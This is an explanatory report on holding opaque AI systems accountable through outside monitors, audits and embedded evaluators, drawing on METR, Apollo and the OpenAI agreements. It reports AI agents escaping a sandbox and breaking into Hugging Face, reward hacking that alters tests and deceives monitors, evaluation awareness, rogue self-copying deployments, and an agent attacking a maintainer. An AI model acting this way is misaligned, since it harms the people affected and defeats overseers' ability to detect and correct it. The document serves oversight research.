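# Can external monitoring, adversarial scrutiny and competing critics keep opaque AI systems accountable?

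## What holding an opaque AI system to account involves

AI accountability concerns who must explain what an AI system does, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. Societies have long held people and organisations to account in this way, with parliaments questioning ministers, courts hearing claims against companies, and auditors checking financial records. AI systems fit these arrangements badly because the most capable ones are opaque. People can see what such a system produces, but even the engineers who built it cannot reliably tell why it produced it.

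One proposed answer is to have outside monitors, hostile testers, rival AI systems that criticise one another's answers, and a critical public put pressure on both the system and the company that builds it. Proponents hope that scrutiny from enough sources will expose bad conduct, and deter some of it, even though nobody can look inside the model and find its reasons.

### The actor and the forum

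Much of the writing on AI accountability takes its definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens wanted a way to establish whether officials and agencies answered to anybody, and found that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which could be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, for instance. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

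The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and passes judgment. The consequences for the actor range from a fine to a career ruined by bad publicity. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough without consequences. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of a sanction separates being answerable from volunteering information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not come from the forum itself. Audit offices, for example, usually expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Outside testers of AI models are often in the same position, since they can find and publish a fault but depend on somebody else to act on it.

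An Australian episode from 2026 went through most of these stages. On 18 June an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), reported that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The information came late, and it reached the government only because the company had reviewed its own training incidents. Questioning followed on 6 October, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney; Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to come. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said that the delay deeply disappointed him, and Kwon conceded that the response "was not good enough".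 The government had set up a task force and was considering new rules. Up to that point the company had suffered embarrassment, a mild consequence in Bovens's sense.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same scheme to AI and adds a last step, in which the system is updated after a judgement to protect people from future harm. Bovens similarly notes that although accountability concerns past conduct, actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies beforehand. This deterrent effect matters a good deal for AI, because an account of an irreversible accident can only protect people who might be harmed later.

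### Transparency, explainability, responsibility and control

Transparency is one of four related ideas often substituted for accountability. It gives a forum information to work with, but a company can publish a great deal without having to answer to anyone for it. The published material may also be hard to interpret. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, recalls that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on what it meant.

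Explainability is a property of the system, the degree to which a person can understand why it produced a given output. It helps those who hold the system's operators to account, but explainability and accountability can each exist without the other. A bank might understand its credit model perfectly and still refuse to discuss a decision with the applicant. A regulator can hold a company to account for a model that nobody understands by asking why the company used it anyway.

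Whether accountability requires responsibility is more contested. Lechterman describes a prominent philosophical view that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. In her 1996 study of accountability and computers, Helen Nissenbaum links the two more loosely, so that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Her version suits AI better, because a developer may neither intend nor foresee what its model does.

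Control is broader than accountability. Orders, laws and financial incentives all influence conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving model has controlled it and may have made the public safer, but no one has yet explained or justified what the model did.

### The company and the system

The phrase "holding AI to account" doesn't distinguish between two possible actors, the AI system and the company behind it. The company can send an executive to a hearing, hand over documents, obey an order and pay a fine. If the company is the actor, the forum also doesn't need to identify the engineer at fault. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, and he notes that courts often get round it by treating the organisation itself as the actor.

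California took that route on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI, a defendant that can answer the allegations and be made to pay if it loses. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out actions such as running code, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), dismissed the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson objected, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging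 Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when these reports appeared.

Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the decision in discussing the liability of those who deploy automated agents.

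People can inspect, test, retrain and delete the AI system itself. Whether any of this could amount to punishment is unsettled. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could not, because nobody can sue or imprison a model and a model feels no remorse. It adds that better engineering will not remove the difficulty, since there is nothing in the system that a sanction could affect. According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders held in 2004 that AI cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because it lacks the relevant intentions, but that people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

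*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) lists more practical sanctions, such as restricting an agent's access to communication networks, requiring it to hold a bank account that deactivates when the money runs out, and making it pay for computing power. The paper concedes a serious weakness, that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) raises the question of who "the accused" would be when a system runs in many places or exists in several versions. Public opinion does not settle the matter. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with a total of 3,559 participants, who wanted to punish automated agents but did not believe that punishment would deter them or serve as retribution.

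Deleting or retraining a model looks more like repair than punishment. It can matter more to public safety than any fine, but it becomes part of accountability only when someone who can answer for the system has to explain what went wrong and accept the remedy. Punishing only the software could even let the company avoid responsibility by blaming something that loses nothing by being blamed. On present evidence, the workable arrangement is for the company to give the account, drawing much of its evidence from the system.

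### What a monitor is looking at

A language model is a program that has learnt from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by predicting one piece at a time. What it has learnt is stored in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is attractive to monitors because it reads like reasoning, but the model also generates it, and it is not guaranteed to match the process behind the answer.

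Developers usually follow this first training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Low scores resemble punishment only loosely, since nobody asks the model for an explanation. A well-known weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model asked to repair a program might instead alter the tests that check it, and the scorer would record a success. California's complaint alleges this general sort of conduct in models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors about it.

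Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which can behave differently from one another. A monitor who has examined one checkpoint may not have examined the version the public uses, so an honest report has to state which checkpoint the monitor examined.

### Three kinds of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity that people tend to conflate when they call an algorithm a black box. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical skill to read the systems they can see. And machine-learning algorithms are inherently hard to understand at the scale at which they become useful. Burrell wrote about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction also applies to language models. It matters because a remedy for one kind of opacity may do nothing for another.

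Nguyen and colleagues analyse a case in which an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a prominent Python programming library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free and open-source program for building AI agents. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer, too quickly for any human to step in.

Some of what outsiders did not know had simply been kept secret. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person who operated the agent. A register of operators would have ended that secrecy, as would a power to demand the agent's instructions and logs.

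Lack of expertise was a separate obstacle. OpenClaw's documentation was always public, and a programmer reading it could find that the agent's default template contained the line "You're becoming someone", which at least suggests why the agent posed as a person online. A court or a newspaper reader would need help to find that line and judge how much it explains. Independent auditors, engineers on a regulator's staff and plain-language reports can provide that help.

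Neither the operator nor the observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack, and even access to every file might not have told them. Testers could run the agent repeatedly with the template altered to see whether the hostile conduct disappears. This would show what the conduct depends on, but not the model's reasons. Researchers may one day be able to read those reasons from the model's internal numbers. Until then, a society can also decline to use such systems where a precise explanation is part of what makes a decision just. Lechterman gives criminal sentencing as an example.

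In practice, the kinds of opacity reinforce one another. Drawing on the literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues found that commercial secrecy makes systems harder to understand than they need to be. So when a company claims that nobody could have known why its model did something, a forum should first ask what the company has withheld.

### The argument in seven premises

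The case for keeping opaque AI accountable from the outside rests on seven claims.

1. Monitors get enough access to models, records and staff.
2. They can understand what they see, including the reasoning that models write out.
3. Hostile testing finds the faults that matter.
4. When AI critics compete to persuade a judge, the truth has the advantage.
5. The critics do not share the same blind spots, and they do not collude.
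6. Findings bring consequences for the company and changes to the model.
7. All of this continues to hold as AI systems grow more capable.

Most of these premises can be tested against evidence. Monitors' access ranges from an ordinary chat window to internal records, and anyone can ask a monitor what it received. Researchers can give people a model's written reasoning and measure what they understand, or plant a known fault and count how many testers find it. They can also check how often two critics miss the same error. The claim about truth is partly mathematical. Theorists can prove what a debate between AI systems would guarantee under stated assumptions, but whether real models and judges meet those assumptions is an empirical question. The premise about consequences depends on the record of courts, regulators and legislatures, and partly on choice, since a legislature can make it truer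 by passing a law. The last premise is a forecast, which experiments that pit weak overseers against stronger systems can inform only by extrapolation.

None of the seven supplies the standard for judging a model's conduct. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly checks compliance with principles people have already agreed on, and many of the principles for AI are still disputed. He adds that the duty to give an account can expose egregious wrongdoing in the meantime.

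A weak premise does not necessarily defeat the argument, because another may compensate for it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that no single mechanism is sufficient and that companies, auditors, markets, civil society and governments all have a part. If monitors cannot follow a model's reasoning, adversarial tests may still reveal how it behaves. If monitors have poor access, a law that makes the company liable for harm regardless of what they saw may give it a reason to examine the model more closely itself.

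The value of such backup depends on premise 5. Suppose, for illustration, that two monitors each miss one fault in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in five still gets through and the second monitor adds nothing. Premise 6 is harder to replace, because without the prospect of consequences the company can ignore what the other checks find. If premise 7 fails, several of the other premises could weaken together, just when the systems have become most dangerous.

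## What outside monitors may see and publish

The argument's first premise is that monitors get enough access to models, records and staff. For years most outside testers of advanced AI models had little more access than a paying customer. They typed in questions and studied the answers. In 2026 several developers let outsiders read internal records, interview researchers or work on the company's premises. This access revealed things no customer could have learned, though the developers still controlled much of what the outsiders saw and could publish.

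### Queries, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the narrowest kind, the auditor can only send queries to the model and read its outputs. This is enough to prove that a fault exists. For example, an auditor who gets a working nerve agent recipe from a model has shown that it can produce one, without inspecting its internals. A hundred refusals are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different wording might succeed. Auditors can also rarely tell from outputs alone why a model failed.

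White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's stored numbers, called weights, and the values the model computes while it handles a particular input. The auditor can also calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use this to search systematically for harmful inputs.

Auditors with white-box access can also train the model a little further. Suppose a model declines every question about dangerous pathogens. It may lack the knowledge, or its training may have taught it to decline while leaving the knowledge in place. A little extra training can bring out hidden knowledge, which matters because anyone who stole the model could do the same. White-box access makes the search for faults much more thorough, though it doesn't show auditors why the model behaves as it does.

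The remaining kind, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers training data, code, documentation, details of how the company uses the model, and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor with these records can check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a good score nearly worthless. The records also show what the company knew and when. A forum judging the company rather than the model needs this kind of access most.

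Developers worry that auditors with deep access could leak or lose a valuable model. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run white-box tests through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the weights, or can work in a secure room under a strict contract. They also want auditors to state what access they had. A finding of "no serious problems" is stronger evidence after three months with the company's records than after a week of queries.

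Useful outside scrutiny requires more than access. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six conditions for it, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for problems that aren't on any checklist. Proportionality means that the most dangerous systems get the closest examination. Resources include time and computing power as well as money.

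The conditions depend on one another. Good access is of limited value to a team that has only ten days to use it, or that hopes to win another contract from the developer. A well-funded, independent team that sees only a chat window is not much better off.

### Why the final checkpoint comes late

Outside testers have often examined the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in did its damage much earlier in development, so examining the final checkpoint could not have prevented it.

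Apollo gives three reasons for thinking the problem is general. First, companies use new models internally long before they sell them, and some of the worst dangers may arise then. A model might start running copies of itself without permission, for example, or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, safety also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and what staff do when an alarm goes off. A tester who has only the model cannot examine these procedures. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Outsiders who have only the finished product have few ways of finding out whether this has happened.

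OpenAI would dispute part of this history, since it says it has given independent evaluators early checkpoints before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of areas including deception, long autonomous tasks and cyberattack skills. Early checkpoints help with Apollo's complaint about timing but not its complaint about procedures, because evaluators can't tell from a checkpoint who was watching it. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its argument about procedures follows from the nature of the evidence, and a sceptic could check it without trusting Apollo.

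### Four companies open their internal models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the broadest attempt so far to look inside several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR designed the exercise around companies instead of individual models and planned to repeat it periodically, whether or not a product release was near.

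METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive determined efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that limitation to weaken substantially within months.

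The procedure gave the companies less power over the result than some earlier agreements had, under which companies could review and approve the whole evaluation. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits after reading their comments.

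METR is unusually frank about what it gave up in return. Any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information. The public knows that four companies stayed to the end, but would not have been told if one had left after seeing its private report. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting detail was left out without a note. It sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

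That last concession withholds information that customers, regulators and prospective employees would want, namely which of the four companies had the worst safeguards. It also removes the threat of coming last, which might be the strongest pressure a voluntary report could apply. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It says it compromised because it needed good working relationships with the companies. Without them there would have been no report, at least while participation remained voluntary.

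### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large project looked more deeply into a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could keep accelerating, leaving less and less time to test each new model. Outsiders can hardly estimate how fast this is happening, because the company uses its newest models internally before anyone else knows they exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October.

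Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR had internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, counts of the code written by staff and agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, which were agreed beforehand and excluded the most sensitive ones. It also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

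This was mostly outside-the-box access. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received use of the unreleased models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores for them. That is probably acceptable for a question about the pace of research, but it would be a serious weakness in a study of whether the models were safe.

METR's main estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

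The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny adds that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

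METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. On a simple reading, if the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Staff reported much larger effects in informal Slack polls, estimating that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the results.

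METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. thezvi reports that METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages and that the redacted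 parts included its analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore lack much of the evidence for the finding that bears most directly on what happens next.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

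His argument has some force. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it is fast, a public manual on how to do it could add to the danger. But the same redaction could hide a trade secret, a dangerous technique or an embarrassing fact, and outsiders can't tell which. METR can, and it reports that its conclusions survived the redactions, though it concedes that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Another qualified team, or a government office, could read the full version in confidence and report whether it agrees. Readers would then not have to rely on METR alone, and no roadmap would be published.

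Despite the redactions, the public learned something from METR's access that Anthropic's own publications had not made clear. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also said that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

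KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny, but a company's safety commitments may depend on whether it reports being above or below a threshold. Without the private report, an outsider would have had no reason to question the wording.

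### OpenAI's four agreements

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and KSL reported that he supported giving independent evaluators "employee-like" access. McCandlish described METR's study of research speed as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. The October arrangement for those evaluators involves six METR staff.

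By 16 November OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire works on interpretability, which tries to read what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the four "deep access", which could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needed. The details come from the evaluators' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

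| Evaluator | Question | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up research | Internal scores, training figures, documents, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks; Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, staff whom OpenAI selects | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
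| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no public results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
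| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some |

These agreements cover earlier stages of development than a test of the final checkpoint does. Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and read the reasoning traces and rewards from training. If a model began to cheat halfway through training and later learned to hide it, these records might show when it changed. METR will search for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed and can design its own experiments to find them, an opportunity most outside evaluators have never had.

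Conversations with staff are more tightly restricted. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's remark.

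There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. Letting the company choose the witnesses is harder to defend. Evaluators need to meet engineers who are unhappy about safety decisions, and those are the people managers would be least inclined to put on the list.

The restrictions on publication differ too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo had argued in September that some of the worst dangers arise in such models. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and may also take disputes about access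 or redactions to the committee. The committee can ask questions that the public cannot, but it is part of the organisation being examined.

### The promise of employee-like access

Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's critics have put more emphasis on such limits. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but he considers Altman's promise unmet because the pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who calls METR's assignment extremely narrow. In a footnote to its own post, OpenAI acknowledges that the assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

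Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says that in his last week he watched outside evaluators bargain with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have a grievance against OpenAI, but his account agrees with Transluce's description of its terms, under which Transluce can request more access as it works and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

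OpenAI defends the conditions as a balance between deep access and security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It says it developed them with input from the evaluators and that the industry has not yet standardised norms for such work. It describes the agreements as a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. ITPro notes that OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement in which companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. As thezvi points out, OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

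Security justifies some of the conditions. A new evaluator whose laptop holds unreleased checkpoints is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and OpenAI also has to protect its customers' data. OpenAI will screen Transluce's evaluators and give them company devices, which addresses those concerns. Security doesn't obviously explain why the company must choose which employees the evaluators meet, or why it should be the first to rule on every dispute over access. The published terms allow useful investigations of particular questions. An evaluator with an employee's access could also come across a question nobody had agreed on in advance, which is roughly what ASPIRE means by a searching attitude.

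### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even perfect access is of little use if evaluators are afraid to report what they find. On 18 September, shortly after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms on which outsiders should enter AI companies. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt.

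The letter asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It says companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements. The evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a short list of critical interests. They also need funding that will continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. The letter asks that evaluators have the same access as a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

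OpenAI's programme does well on the number and variety of evaluators but falls short on access, as Transluce admits. Payment is less of a problem than one might expect, since Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for the pilot and METR is funded by donations, though both accept computing resources from the companies they study. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that a customer has recently tried to buy is not the disinterested outsider the letter describes, even if its refusal can be read as a sign of independence.

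A donor-funded evaluator can still depend on a company for access. If METR offends Anthropic, it may lose access to the most important unreleased models, while Anthropic loses a reviewer it chose to invite. A commenter on METR's Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR supported this point when it admitted that this need affected its decisions about redactions.

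There is also some evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its automated research posed little risk and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR particularly criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. A few months later, Anthropic invited METR back and gave it more access, and METR then reported that the company had understated the acceleration. This shows that a voluntary evaluator can publicly contradict a company and still be invited back, but it is only one evaluator and one company, and outsiders cannot tell how many criticisms METR softened or left out.

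### What happened to pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, gives firmer evidence of how dependence affects auditors. The law there required certain polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

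Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the repeat measurements under both systems.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old system. This drop matters for the wider argument because it shows that honest reporting changed how companies behaved. The regulator could already punish heavy polluters, and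 truthful audits made that threat more credible.

The changes were made together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements. The auditors in the experiment also competed for paying clients. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, which removes the most obvious source of corruption in Gujarat. But companies can still influence who audits them. OpenAI selected its four evaluators and can reject individual members of Transluce's team.

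The repeat measurements are the hardest part to apply to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with a second probe, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring a model's willingness to deceive. However, a second team could repeat part of an evaluator's work from the same records, without telling the evaluator in advance which part. The main obstacle would be finding enough qualified people whom the companies would let in.

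### Bank examiners

Bank supervision combines outside access with authority, which makes it an attractive model for embedded evaluators. In the United States, federal examiners have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. Teams of examiners have worked inside the largest banks year-round. National banks pay fees for their supervision, but they cannot choose a more lenient examiner, edit the report or end the inspection early. The embedded evaluators of 2026 have less authority than bank examiners because their access comes from an agreement that a company negotiated and could decline to renew.

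The less authority evaluators have to act on their findings, the more they need to publish. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, but a bank regulator can act on a secret report by ordering the bank to change its practices or removing an executive. METR and Apollo need somebody else to act on what they find, so the bank example is weak support for heavily redacting their reports.

Bank examiners also work with more settled standards. They can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, even if people disagree about how to value its assets. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had the same data, but both groups were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on research speed. A legal right to see the records would not have removed that uncertainty.

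Access and authority also do not guarantee that an examiner acts in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

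## Whether people can follow a model's written reasoning

METR, Apollo and Transluce all negotiated access to models' raw chains of thought. That access is useful only if someone can understand the text, and the argument's second premise is that someone can.

Understanding a chain of thought depends on three things. The text must be legible, meaning that a person can read it. It must be faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that drove the answer. And the reader must interpret it correctly, meaning that she understands how those reasons led to the answer. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and writes, in plain English, that the applicant earns too little. If the applicant's postcode decided the outcome instead, the text is legible but unfaithful. If the text mentions both income and postcode, and the postcode tipped the decision, a reader who assumes that income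 did so has misinterpreted a faithful text.

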